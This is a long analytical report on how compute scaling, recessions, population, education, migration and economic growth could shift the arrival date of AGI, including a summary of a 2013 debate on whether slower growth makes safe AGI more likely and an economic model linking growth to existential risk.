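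Construction could slow AI companies down before they run out of money. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, while a $3 billion data centre takes one or two years. A $300 billion investment might need a new chip factory, which takes four or five years.

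Investors will probably also want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for another ten times as large, so longer construction times mean longer waits between expansions. OpenAI had over $15 billion of computing hardware in 2025, and that stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, someone would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects delays to push that back to around 2035.

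More money can shorten some of these delays. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, a job that normally takes one to two years. The leading companies have not shown a slowdown so far either. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI's spending on computing power is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, both faster than the 2.2-fold growth assumed in 2025. These figures count against an early slowdown, though the forecast delays mostly affect much larger projects than these companies have built so far.

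A slowdown in the growth of computing power would delay the hardest milestones most. Whitfill and colleagues modelled how task length depends on computing power, using OpenAI's 2025 projections that its computing power would grow at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In their model, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for 80 per cent reliability is longer, at the seven years mentioned earlier, because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown.

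They tested the link between computing power and task length on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of different sizes trained with the same methods. Task length rose with computing power at about the same rate in both families, although the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. If the levelling-off is real, the delays get longer, and AI that completes week-long tasks arrives seven years late rather than two.

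By the model's rough estimate, extra staff could help only a little. If OpenAI's workforce kept growing by 60 per cent a year while growth in its computing power halved, growth in task length would fall by about 45 per cent instead of 50. This estimate counts only human staff.

Other forecasters expect slower progress even without a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* extrapolates AI's effect on the economy instead of its computing power. On this trend, AI could do all remote work in roughly a decade, but the article predicts that the trend will slow. If the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast is right, though, AI that can take over AI research will arrive before most of these limits take effect.

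### Recessions and AI busts

A recession may affect AI spending more by changing the share of output that goes to AI than by reducing output. Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* describes a warning scenario in which AI disappoints, companies sharply cut investment and American stocks fall by 20 per cent. In that scenario, the world economy is 1.1 per cent below the IMF's main forecast by 2028.

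If computing power grows fivefold a year and AI companies keep their share of a world economy 1.1 per cent smaller, the earlier date-shift formula gives a delay of two or three days in AGI's arrival. If their share also fell to half of what it would have been, the delay would be about five months (this reference's own illustration). The real delay could be longer, because investors who have just lost a lot of money might not let spending return to its previous growth rate.

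The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s ended when investment in networks collapsed after peaking at 1.2 per cent of American GDP in 2000. Slok says the collapse tipped the economy into recession, not the other way round. AI investment is now similarly vulnerable. On 30 October 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because investors were worried about AI spending.

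Companies generally cut research in recessions, when profits fall and credit is harder to get. Funders cut AI research sharply in the mid-1970s and again from the late 1980s, periods known as "AI winters". Both overlapped with recessions, but funders were also disappointed that AI hadn't done what researchers had promised. With only two cases, the effect of the recessions is hard to separate from the effect of the disappointment.

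Computing power would fall more slowly than spending. Google expects its servers to last about six years and its data centres between seven and 40, so a company that stopped buying chips could keep using the ones it has. Many companies have also committed to future purchases. At the end of September Google had $924 billion of these commitments, though some were for things other than AI hardware.

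### Countries with people or money but little AI

Comparing countries gives a different result from looking at changes over time. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and 26 per cent of its output, but Goldman Sachs estimates that it gets 58 per cent of AI investment. The comparison below is this reference's own calculation from that estimate, the IMF's output figures and rounded populations.

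| | United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.35 billion | 7.9 billion |
| Output per person | $92,000 | $11,500 |
| AI investment per person | $1,700 | $53 |
| AI investment as a share of output | 1.8% | 0.5% |

The United States gets about 32 times as much AI investment per person as the rest of the world. Its output per person is about eight times as high, and it invests four times as large a share of that output in AI. Income explains more of this gap than the AI share does, but the share explains nearly all of the change in AI investment over the past year. The two results differ because income varies much more between countries than it does within one country over a year.

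The figures show where companies build, which isn't always where the money comes from or where the customers live. SoftBank, a Japanese company, is one of OpenAI's largest investors, so Japanese savings can speed up AI development even if Japan has no leading laboratory.

China is the main exception to American dominance. According to the IMF, the United States and China together accounted for more than 75 per cent of net imports of AI hardware in 2025 and have built 57 per cent of new data centres since 2024. China's income per person is far below Europe's, but its companies and government have put much more effort into building AI than Europe's have.

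A rich region with excellent researchers can still fall behind in AI if its companies and investors don't put enough money into it. The European Union has about 450 million people, more than the United States, and roughly two-thirds of US output. Yet European companies own none of the five developers with the most computing power in Epoch AI's comparison. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google bought it in 2014 and now pays for its chips. Making Europe 10 per cent richer would probably advance AI less than raising its AI investment to the American rate.

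A large population isn't enough either. India has more people than any other country and its economy is growing by about 7 per cent a year, but it too owns none of the five. But the IMF counts it among the important participants in building AI infrastructure, so it may matter more later.

Some of the link between wealth and AI exists because AI makes countries richer. Taiwan has only about 23 million people but makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The IMF expects its economy to grow by 10.7 per cent in 2026, with much of that growth coming from sales of AI hardware. Simply comparing growth rates would make it look as though faster growth leads countries to contribute more to AI, when AI is causing the growth.

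### A study that seems to show population growth doesn't matter

In their preprint *No evidence ageing or declining populations compromise socio-economic performance of countries*, Bradshaw and McDermott (2025) examine nine measures of how well countries are doing, including spending on research and development as a share of output and patent applications per person. They report that countries with slow or negative population growth do better on average on all nine.

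They used a machine-learning method that looks for patterns without assuming a straight-line relationship. It predicted each measure from population size, population growth, and the number of people over 65 relative to those of working age. To stop neighbouring countries from dominating the results, they repeated the analysis on 10,000 random samples drawn equally from six regions.

Even in their own models, slow population growth does little to explain higher research spending or more patents. The age of the population matters far more, accounting for 41 to 92 per cent of the models' explanatory power for research spending and 52 to 89 per cent for patents.

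Age is probably not the cause either. People in rich countries live longer and have fewer children, so the populations are older. Rich countries can also afford more universities and laboratories. The models don't include income as a predictor, so they can't separate an effect of ageing from an effect of wealth.

Bradshaw and McDermott also followed countries over time and found that most of those with a clear trend did better as they aged. But most countries also got richer over the same years. If, to use this reference's own hypothetical numbers, rising income adds 1 percentage point to a country's research spending over thirty years and ageing takes away 0.3 points, spending still rises by 0.7 points as the population ages. The country would then be counted as evidence that ageing does no harm.

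The larger problem with applying these studies to AGI is that they measure research relative to each country's size. A country of 10 million people with 100 patents per million produces 1,000 patents, while a country of 100 million with half that rate produces 5,000. The larger country adds more to the world's stock of ideas even though it scores lower on this measure.

Ideas also cross borders, so a country with a shrinking population can do well as long as people elsewhere keep inventing. The population data run from 1950 to 2021, and the world's population grew every year in that period, so no country in the study had to cope with a shrinking world population. The preprint recommends immigration as a remedy for labour shortages, which can help one country but doesn't increase the world's population. It also claims that no credible projection has world population falling, although the UN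 expects a decline from the 2080s.

The study shows that a country with slow population growth can still do a lot of research, which semi-endogenous growth theory also allows. Comparing countries with similar incomes would give a fairer estimate of how slow population growth affects a country's own research, but it couldn't measure how much the world would lose if there were fewer researchers everywhere.

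## Which people matter, and how soon

More births in rich countries, better schooling, migration and growth in poorer countries could all add people or money to AI research, but the delays range from months to decades. An engineer who moves from Lagos to San Francisco can start work as soon as she has a visa and a job, while a baby born in San Francisco needs more than twenty years.

### Children born in 2027

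A child born in 2027 turns 23 in 2050 and could start doing research at about that age, but her best work would probably come later. Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017) found in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* that inventors most often get their highest-impact patents in their mid-forties, which this child would reach in the early 2070s.

AGI may arrive sooner than that. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports a survey of AI experts from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Half of 80 per cent is 40 per cent, so the chance of no AGI by 2050 is about 60 per cent. This calculation is a simplification because it treats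 the panel's medians as one person's forecast, and the experts who answered 80 per cent may not be the ones who answered 2050.

The 60 per cent is probably too high. The institute's definition of AGI is demanding, since it requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress. Its median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80 per cent success, but before the survey closed a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The fastest forecasts, such as the AI Futures Project's, give almost no probability to AGI arriving after 2050.

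The table applies the panel's figures to changes made in 2027. The dates are this report's own estimates and assume that people start research at 23. The date for a growing country is the roughest, and allows about 15 years for its universities to expand.

| Change in 2027 | First extra research | Chance that AGI comes later, or not this century |
|---|---|---|
| An experienced researcher migrates | 2027 or 2028 | Nearly 100% |
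| A talented 17-year-old gets a university place she would have missed | 2033 | Over 80% |
| A ten-year-old moves to a better school | 2040 | Just under 80% |
| A poorer country starts to grow faster | Early 2040s | About 75% |
| A baby is born | 2050 | 60% |

Extra births slow research slightly until 2050, because raising children takes adults' time and money. Suppose parents have a million extra babies in 2027, each baby takes up half a year of full-time work between its two parents, and one working adult in 10,000 is an AI researcher (this reference's own illustration). AI research then loses 50 person-years of work. If one in 10,000 of the children also becomes an AI researcher, those 100 people make up the loss in the first six months of their careers, but not until 2050. Parents of young children also save less and governments spend more on schools, which leaves less money for investment.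 These losses are far too small to change AGI's date noticeably, but if AGI arrives before 2050, more births now would, if anything, delay it.

### Talent that goes undiscovered

The gain from better schooling depends on how many talented people never become researchers.

*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) measured this loss among teenagers who had already proved their talent. It followed the 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school pupils, between 1981 and 2000. Allowing for their scores and the year they competed, contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics than those from high-income countries, and about half as likely to earn one from a top university. They also published 34 per cent fewer papers and received 56 per cent fewer citations.

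Both percentages are unconverted coefficients from a regression on logarithms, and reading these as percentages overstates large gaps. The exact figures are about 29 and 43 per cent (this reference's own calculation), which is still a big loss among people with equal scores.

Equal scores may not mean equal talent, though. A contestant from a poor country may have trained harder because a medal helps her get into a good university, or she may prefer a better-paid career to mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule found no sign that medallists from poorer countries were more likely to work in other academic fields or in visible industry jobs. A preference for better pay could even help AI research, since AI companies pay far more than mathematics departments.

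If olympiad contestants from every country published as much as those from rich countries, the group's output would rise by about 10 per cent and its citations by 17 per cent. By the earlier estimate, 10 per cent more AI researchers would put AI research only about 11 days ahead of schedule. So helping more contestants have research careers would hardly change when AGI arrives while AI's inputs grow this fast.

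The larger loss is among children who never reach the olympiad. High-income countries have about 15 per cent of the world's people but 64 per cent of the gold medallists. The rules explain some of this, since each country can send only six contestants, whatever its population. But Agarwal and Gaule note that Ethiopia, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, each with over 20 million people, had never sent a team.

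Bell and colleagues linked American patent records from 1996 to 2014 to tax returns, which gave them data on 1.2 million inventors. Children with parents in the top 1 per cent of incomes were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes.

Early ability explains only part of this gap. Bell and colleagues also had test scores for 2.5 million children from New York City's public schools. Maths scores at about age eight accounted for less than a third of the gap between children from high- and low-income families, while scores at about age 13 accounted for half. This suggests that poorer children fall behind as they grow up. But a test at age eight could easily miss some of the ability that matters for invention.

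Bell and colleagues got around this problem by looking at what people invented. Boston residents who grew up in Silicon Valley patent computer technology unusually often, and those who grew up in Minneapolis, where many companies make medical devices, patent medical devices unusually often. Girls are more likely to invent in a field if women in their area did, but the number of male inventors there makes no difference to them. Inherited talent is unlikely to produce such a specific pattern, so contact with inventors during childhood is the better explanation. Moving a child from an area at the 25th percentile for invention, such as New Orleans, to one at the 75th, such as Austin, would raise her chance of becoming an inventor by 17 to 50 per cent.

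Bell and colleagues also estimate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from high-income families. The extra inventors needn't be worse than the existing ones, because inventors from these groups already get about as many citations as other inventors. But Bell and colleagues didn't test any policy that could produce such a change, and most of the new inventors would work on something other than AI. Children who are ten in 2027 also wouldn't start inventing until about 2040.

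### Where AI researchers study and work

Migration is faster because somebody else has already raised and educated the researcher.

The latest figures come from *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published in September 2026. It covers more than 10,000 authors with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the most selective in AI, and compares them with a smaller sample from 2022. It classifies people by the country where they took their first degree, which is usually but not always where they were born.

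| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, work in China | 57% | 69% |

Only 13 per cent of the 2025 authors took their first degree in the United States, and 89 per cent of that group work there. Since 34 per cent of all the authors work in the United States, about two-thirds of AI researchers there must have taken their first degree in another country. By the same reasoning, nearly all AI researchers in China took theirs in China (both are this reference's own calculations). For every researcher with an American first degree who works in China, 30 with Chinese first degrees work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

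Other counts show the same shift. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, The Economist found that half of the researchers presenting at the 2025 conference began their careers in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019. Nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with about 30 per cent in the West, so many have most of their careers ahead of them. But conference papers are an imperfect guide to who is bringing AGI closer, because the leading companies keep much of their best work secret.

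China's rise also shows how quickly universities can train more researchers without any extra births. About 100 people with Chinese first degrees had papers at NeurIPS in 2009, and nearly 1,000 did a decade later, according to MacroPolo (2019), the think tank that began the series Carnegie has continued. If 57 per cent of all 25,677 authors in 2025 had Chinese first degrees, there were about 14,600 of them that year (this reference's own calculation). The number of capable researchers rose much less than these counts did, because the conference grew enormously. But the share of authors with Chinese first degrees rose from about a quarter to more than half in roughly six years.

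### Whether migration adds research or only moves it

When a researcher moves from Beijing to California, the world still has the same number of researchers, so the move brings AGI closer only if she gets more done in California, perhaps because she has more chips or better colleagues. The effect also depends on whether she takes a job from someone else.

Suppose a researcher produces 1 unit of research a year at home and 3 after moving (numbers invented for this report). If her new employer creates a job for her, the world gains 2 units a year. If she instead takes the job of a local researcher, whose output falls from 2.5 units to 1 in another job, the world gains only half a unit, a quarter of the gain without displacement.

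Agarwal and Gaule cite a 2012 study by George Borjas and Kirk Doran, which found that Russian mathematicians who came to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed displaced some American ones. This is not surprising, because universities have a limited number of posts. Agarwal and Gaule still think it is better for the advance of knowledge if the most talented people do the research, even if others lose their places.

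AI companies are less likely than mathematics departments to have a fixed number of jobs, since the leading ones have been adding staff quickly. But a new employee still has to share the company's chips. The evidence weakly suggests that computing power limits progress more than the number of researchers does. If so, an extra person of ordinary ability adds little in California either, and migration helps mainly by bringing in people whose ideas make better use of the chips.

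Governments are now changing which AI researchers can move between countries. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, while China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers them large grants. So far, most of the Chinese researchers already in the United States seem to have stayed. An earlier Carnegie Endowment study (2025) followed up on 100 Chinese researchers who had been in the United States, drawn from a sample of 2019 NeurIPS conference authors. According to KrASIA, 87 were still in the United States, ten were in China and three had gone elsewhere.

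Chinese researchers can now do frontier research without moving to the United States. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* notes that a team educated entirely in China built the DeepSeek model that rivalled American systems in January 2025. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, describes a study by the Hoover Institution and Stanford that found frontier researchers in China who had never trained, worked or published abroad. Tighter American visas therefore reduce the world's research only by the difference between what these people would achieve in the United States and in China. American limits on chip exports probably widen that difference by leaving researchers in China with less computing power.

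### Growth in poorer countries

Faster growth in a poor country could help AI companies by giving them more customers, but probably not soon. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) gives reasons to expect poor countries to be late in using AI productively. Businesses there pay more to borrow, often lack reliable electricity and internet, and save less by replacing workers. In the paper's example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves $15,000 if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but loses $48,000 if it replaces a worker in Lilongwe, Malawi, who costs $2,000.

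Coefficient Giving turns these disadvantages into a delay:

delay = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If machines are ten times as expensive relative to workers in a poor country, and their cost halves every three years, the country adopts them about ten years late. Coefficient Giving's central guess is also ten years. The figure is uncertain. Software that does office work should spread faster than robots, because its users don't need expensive machinery. The internet reached poor countries only about six years after rich ones. But the smartphone, which is cheap compared with most industrial machinery, took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

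These countries are also a small part of the market. Low- and middle-income countries outside China have 5.4 billion people with an average income of $4,200, which is about a fifth of world output. If they grew by an extra percentage point a year for a decade, they would end up 10 per cent richer than otherwise. Assuming they invest 0.5 per cent of their output in AI, the average outside the United States, this would raise world AI investment by a little over 1 per cent. That would bring AGI forward by two or three days if computing power grows fivefold a year, or by four or five months if AI's inputs grow only as fast as the world economy. Making the United States 10 per cent richer would raise AI investment about five times as much. These figures are this reference's own calculations, and they overstate the poorer countries' effect because the 0.5 per cent average includes Europe, Japan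 and China.

It takes longer to gain researchers than customers, because a government has to collect more tax, build schools and train teachers before the first pupils reach university. Even then, a poor country with good graduates may have no AI laboratory to employ them.

*The Next Einstein Could Be From Anywhere* argues that growth in developing countries matters for progress because so much talent there goes unused. That is persuasive for progress over the next century. For AI research in the next decade or two, it would be quicker to find talented teenagers who are already alive and pay for them to study where the laboratories are. Agarwal and Gaule suggest fellowships and places at leading universities, which they think would not be particularly expensive. With this migration, AI research would depend much less on growth in the students' home countries.

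Growth in poorer countries would matter much more if AGI were several decades away, because other countries might by then have followed China's path. India is the most obvious candidate, because it is large and Hillebrandt expects its number of researchers to rise. But India's share of leading AI researchers fell by 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, and Carnegie's ranking of top institutions includes none in India.

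## The view that slower growth makes AGI safer

The usual view is that growth improves humanity's prospects, even if more people or more wealth bring AGI forward. *Empowerment and catastrophic risk*, a post by the charity recommender GiveWell, argues that faster development raises the odds of an extremely bright future.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, suggested that slower growth would make AGI safer. FAI stands for Friendly AI, his term for an AGI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was then working on the theory of such a system. He wanted to know whether a good person should pass up chances to speed up the world economy. He wasn't proposing that anyone slow it down, which he thought would be risky and have little effect.

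### Why extra people and chips might help the wrong project

Yudkowsky expects humanity's future to depend mostly on whether somebody builds a safe AGI before somebody else builds an unsafe one. To build a safe one, researchers need a way to give it the right goals and a theory of how it can keep improving itself without those goals drifting. He thinks this work consists of insights that build on one another, so a thousand researchers can't start on the tenth insight until somebody has had the ninth.

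The builders of an unsafe AGI can skip most of that. They can split the work among many teams, combine the results, and use more computing power to make up for what they don't understand. Faster growth supplies more people and more chips, so it speeds up the unsafe project more than the safe one.

Suppose an unsafe AGI takes 3,000 person-years of work, which can be divided among any number of people, and 100 people are working on it. A safe AGI takes 25 insights, each of which takes a year no matter how many people look for it. The table, which is this reference's own illustration, shows how long each project takes.

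| Staff on both projects | Unsafe AGI | Safe AGI | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays level | 30 years | 25 years | Safe |
| Grows 1% a year | 26 years | 25 years | Safe |
| Grows 4% a year | 20 years | 25 years | Unsafe |
| Doubles at once, then stays level | 15 years | 25 years | Unsafe |

Both projects get the same extra staff, but only one of them can use it.

Yudkowsky is in effect claiming that λ, the strength with which a bigger workforce speeds up research, is lower for safety research than for other AI research. The table exaggerates the difference by setting λ at 0 for safety research and 1 for the rest. If λ were 0.5 for the safe project and 0.75 for the unsafe one, doubling both workforces would shorten each project to just under 18 years. The safe AGI would still arrive first, by about two months.

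Growth also pays for safety research and produces more geniuses, some of whom will work on it. He acknowledges this objection but argues that growth does the same for AGI development, which can make better use of the money and the geniuses.

Yudkowsky was much more confident about the benefits of slower chip progress than about those of a stagnant economy. In reply to a commenter, he said he thought humanity would have a much higher chance of survival if chips improved by only 4 or 5 per cent a year. With weaker hardware, researchers would need much better algorithms before they could build AGI, and people might find ways to raise human intelligence first.

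### Whether safety research really divides badly

Several readers doubted that safety research is as sequential as he thought. One, posting as Vaniver, suspected that people see their own work as sequential and other people's as easy to divide up. Vaniver suggested asking people whether they would rather have two copies of themselves for six months or one for a year. Someone who would choose the year for their own field but the two copies for another field may just know their own field better. Another reader, owencb, pointed out that institutions such as peer review already let many people work on problems that look sequential, and that mathematicians explore new areas quickly this way.

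Extra wealth might also help safety research more than chip research. The commenter jimrandomh argued that chip research already had all the money it could use, while safety research had very little. Yudkowsky answered that unsafe AGI depends on the total amount of work people do, so growth would still bring it sooner even if chips improved no faster.

Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, accepted his other assumptions but reached the opposite conclusion. If income grows but population doesn't, the number of researchers needn't change much. Each researcher gets more done in a lifetime, because technology saves time on everything else. One person can then do in sequence what several people would have done in parallel. Suppose a safety problem takes one person 20,000 hours of thought, and she can work on it for 1,000 hours a year (again this reference's own illustration).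 She needs 20 years. If better technology frees another 250 hours a year, she needs 16, and nobody has to take over halfway through and learn what she already knew.

Grace replied that a larger population puts more people to work at the same time, which is what Yudkowsky worried about, but that higher income per person needn't do so. But a richer world can hire more AI researchers and buy them more chips, and Grace gives no reason to think that the time each person saves matters more. Paul Christiano, who later led a safety team at OpenAI, agreed with her and expected only a small shift of people from other work into AI. The shift since then has been large, though rising wealth caused little of it.

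Wei Dai, a cryptographer, thought that giving an AI the right goals would be harder than keeping those goals stable, and that it was more a philosophical problem than a technical one. The world has plenty of technical talent to recruit but much less spare philosophical talent. He also suggested that a safe AGI might only need to design a successor and pass on its goals a few times, rather than rewrite itself endlessly. If he is right, the long chain of mathematical insights might not be necessary, though the philosophy could take just as long.

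### If everything slows down together

A commenter called mwengler raised a simpler objection. If a slower economy slows all research equally, the same project still wins, only later. In the table above, that would mean 60 years for the unsafe AGI and 50 for the safe one.

Wei Dai argued that slower growth can make AGI safer even if safety research isn't sequential. Suppose an unsafe AGI takes 1,000 units of work and a safe one takes 2,000, and the world does 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. With no economic growth, the unsafe AGI arrives in 100 years. If growth raises both rates by 5 per cent a year, it arrives in about 36 years (he rounds this to 35). In either case, safety researchers have finished 100 of their 2,000 units by the time it arrives. But without growth, people have had 100 years to notice the problem and put more effort into safety.

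Yudkowsky agreed, and expected the help to come from effective altruists and like-minded people, whose numbers were growing faster than the economy. If safety work grows by 15 per cent a year whatever the economy does, the safe AGI takes about 41 years by this reference's own calculation. That is nearly 60 years early in the stagnant world and five years late in the growing one.

This example only works if economic growth does nothing to speed up the safety movement. If 5 per cent economic growth also raised the growth of safety work from 15 to 20 per cent, the safe AGI would take about 33 years and arrive first in both worlds. The break-even growth rate for safety work is about 18 per cent. The commenter owencb called this the strongest argument that growth might be bad, but noted that the argument depends on how much the economy speeds up the movement. He expected some effect, probably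 less than proportional, but didn't know how anyone could measure it.

Dai's version seems better than the original, because it requires only that people are starting to take a neglected problem seriously. But during the debate, both he and Yudkowsky became less sure that slower growth was better.

### Christiano's five claims

Christiano's main objection was that the argument depends on too many doubtful claims. He listed five, gave none of them more than a 50 per cent chance, and put the chance that all five were true at under 1 per cent. The table lists them with the odds Yudkowsky gave in reply.

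| Claim | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| The future depends above all on whether AGI is safe | At most 50% | 5 to 1 or 10 to 1 in favour |
| AGI will arrive quite soon, and work on it has begun | At most 50% | Doesn't matter |
| Safety depends mainly on a theory of how an AI keeps its goals | At most 50% | 2 to 1 up to 4 to 1, with the next claim |
| That theory is hard mainly because its steps must come in order | At most 50% | Included above |
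| A 1% boost to the economy this year noticeably changes how far AI research runs in parallel | At most 50% | At least 10 to 1 |

Multiplying the second column of odds gives a probability of roughly 50 to 66 per cent (this report's calculation), at least fifty times Christiano's figure.

Yudkowsky also objected to the method. He said anyone can make an event look improbable, even one that has already happened, by breaking it into a long list of conditions. A sceptic could have done this to the moon landing by listing unnecessary steps and leaving out other ways to get there. People also tend to forget that later claims become more likely once the first few are true. Christiano replied that most events that happened really were unlikely beforehand. The same complaint could be made about a winning lottery number, but it was still right to bet against that number before the draw.

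Chris Hallquist, another commenter, looked for psychological research on the question. Most of what he found concerned lists of alternatives, not lists of conditions. People give a higher probability that somebody died of "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than that the person died of natural causes. This shows that how you divide a question affects the answer, but it doesn't show whether Christiano's division was misleading.

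The two men also disagreed about the size of the effect. Christiano guessed that even if all five claims were true, a year of 1 per cent higher productivity would make the future only about 0.002 per cent worse. He gave the claims a 1 per cent chance of all being true, which reduced the expected harm to 0.00002 per cent. He thought other effects of growth, such as better education and a lower total risk of war, would easily outweigh this. Yudkowsky wanted a specific story in which one of those effects led to a safer AGI, and found the ones Christiano offered too vague. The next section covers a later economic model in which growth lowers the total risk.

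Christiano was right that the claims are less certain than the original post makes them sound. But multiplying five probabilities of 50 per cent or less treats the claims as more independent than they are. Somebody who thinks safety requires a deep mathematical theory will probably also think the theory has to be developed in sequence, so the third and fourth claims should perhaps count as one and a half claims. Dai's version of the argument doesn't need either claim.

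### Politics in a stagnant world

Slow growth would also change the society that builds AGI. Eli Tyre, commenting years after the original debate, wanted people to develop it in a time of trust and plenty, and worried that a long stagnation would make society bitter and cutthroat. When the economy doesn't grow, one group can get richer only if another gets poorer.

An anonymous commenter made the related argument that a good outcome may require powerful people to cooperate and think far ahead, whereas voters in a stagnant democracy might take technological risks to restore growth and ignore anyone who urges caution. Yudkowsky answered that the reverse is just as easy to argue, since people in a slump might take warnings about technology seriously while people in a boom rush ahead with everything. The commenter replied that people in a slump are pessimistic in a different way. They are disappointed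 that technology has done so little, which gives them no reason to fear it.

This reply is persuasive for the kind of stagnation associated with falling birth rates or weak productivity. A government that badly needs growth will find it hard to turn down a technology expected to provide it. But a boom also creates pressure to keep developing AI, because companies that are making money from it don't want to stop.

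Douglas Reay suggested that slow growth prolongs the period in which poor countries have high birth rates, so the world ends up with more people, more of whom are desperate. Desperate people might support reckless decisions about AI for nationalistic reasons. Another commenter thought a poor country was very unlikely to develop AGI first. Reay agreed, but pointed out that a small, rich country with a good computer industry may make worse decisions if it has a large, poor neighbour with a strong army.

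Lower birth rates might make war less likely. A country with fewer people has less need for its neighbours' land and resources, and parents with one child may be less willing to send that child to fight. Having fewer children also leaves more money and schooling for each. But a smaller population produces fewer ideas, which could leave everyone poorer in the long run and so make politics worse. Neither effect is reliable enough to support a strong conclusion. Russia, for example, invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though its fertility was well below replacement.

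The cause of a slowdown may matter more than the slowdown itself. The commenter Kawoomba observed that research is such a small part of the world economy that almost anything can outweigh the effect of growth on it. For example, a cold war between the United States and China would slow growth but speed up research on technology with military uses. AGI could then arrive sooner, in a poorer and more hostile world. Yudkowsky agreed that other influences could easily outweigh growth. So even if slower growth made AGI safer, a trade war or a recession might not.

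### How well the argument fits AI today

In 2013 nobody had a system remotely like AGI to study, so safety research was largely theoretical. The debate treated safe and unsafe AGI as separate projects with different designs. A commenter called "answer" asked whether the two might use the same methods and differ only in their goals. Another commenter, knb, replied that the builders of a safe AGI would have to understand the whole system, so its code would probably be clean and simple, while the builders of an unsafe one could succeed with messy code that nobody understood if they had enough processing power.

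AI companies took the second route. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large models and do safety research on them. They train a model to behave better, examine its internals for signs of what it is computing, and test whether it will deceive people or sabotage their work. Different teams can do much of this at the same time. So the premise that safety research can't use more people is much less plausible than it was, unless systems far more capable than people turn out to need the kind of theory Yudkowsky had in mind.

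The rest of AI research doesn't divide perfectly either, since extra staff can't make a three-month training run finish in one.

The argument that slower growth makes AGI safer works better for computing power than for the number of researchers, because computing power probably limits AI progress more. But safety researchers need computing power too, so more chips help both safety and capabilities research. Safety gains as much as capabilities only if companies give safety researchers their share of the new chips and those researchers use them equally well.

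One part of safety research still has to happen in order, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Suppose it takes nine months to find and fix the serious problems in each new generation of models (this reference's own illustration). Researchers would finish in time if a new generation came out every year, but if one came out every six months, they would fall further behind each time. More staff would help, but some tests take months because researchers have to watch how people use the system. Slower progress would leave more time for this work, provided that companies used the time that way. A later section discusses whether they would.

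But slower economic growth would hardly provide that time as long as a world 10 per cent richer would reach AGI only about 22 days sooner. Suppose the safety work is equally likely to finish at any time from five years before AGI to five years after, and that extra wealth doesn't speed it up. The probability that those 22 days would cause AGI to arrive before the safety work is finished, when it otherwise wouldn't have, is then about 0.6 per cent. If AI's inputs grew only as fast as the world economy, the same extra wealth would bring AGI 3.2 years sooner, and the probability would be 32 per cent (both probabilities are this reference's own illustration). For now, the argument applies much more to how fast companies expand their computing power than to how fast populations or economies grow.

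## The view that growth lowers the total risk

Slower growth might leave more time to make AGI safe, but it also leaves humanity exposed for longer to dangers it already faces, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that the growth rate with the lowest total risk of an existential catastrophe is typically above zero and may easily be high. They think growth brings protective technologies sooner and makes people rich enough to want to pay for safety. When growth is below the safest rate, speeding it up makes people both richer and safer.

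Aschenbrenner posted the first draft of the paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, online as leopold (2019), and a fuller version followed in Aschenbrenner (2020). In that model, people produced either consumer goods or safety goods, and long-run growth came from a growing population. In a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) made technology improve at a steady rate whatever the population does. They also replaced safety goods with the share of output that people give up to reduce risk, as *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes.

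In 2024 they called the supposed choice between growth and survival "typically illusory". Their 2025 position is more modest and easier to defend. They looked for the safest growth rate, which leaves open the possibility that growth can be too fast.

### Yearly risk and total risk

The formula below comes from the 2024 version, with new letters because earlier equations already use the Greek ones:

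yearly risk = k × A^a × x^b

- A is the level of technology, which sets how much people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety.
- x is the fraction of this that they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by paying for disease monitoring or by banning dangerous products.
- a is how strongly better technology raises the risk.
- b is how strongly giving up consumption lowers it.
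- k sets the overall size of the risk.

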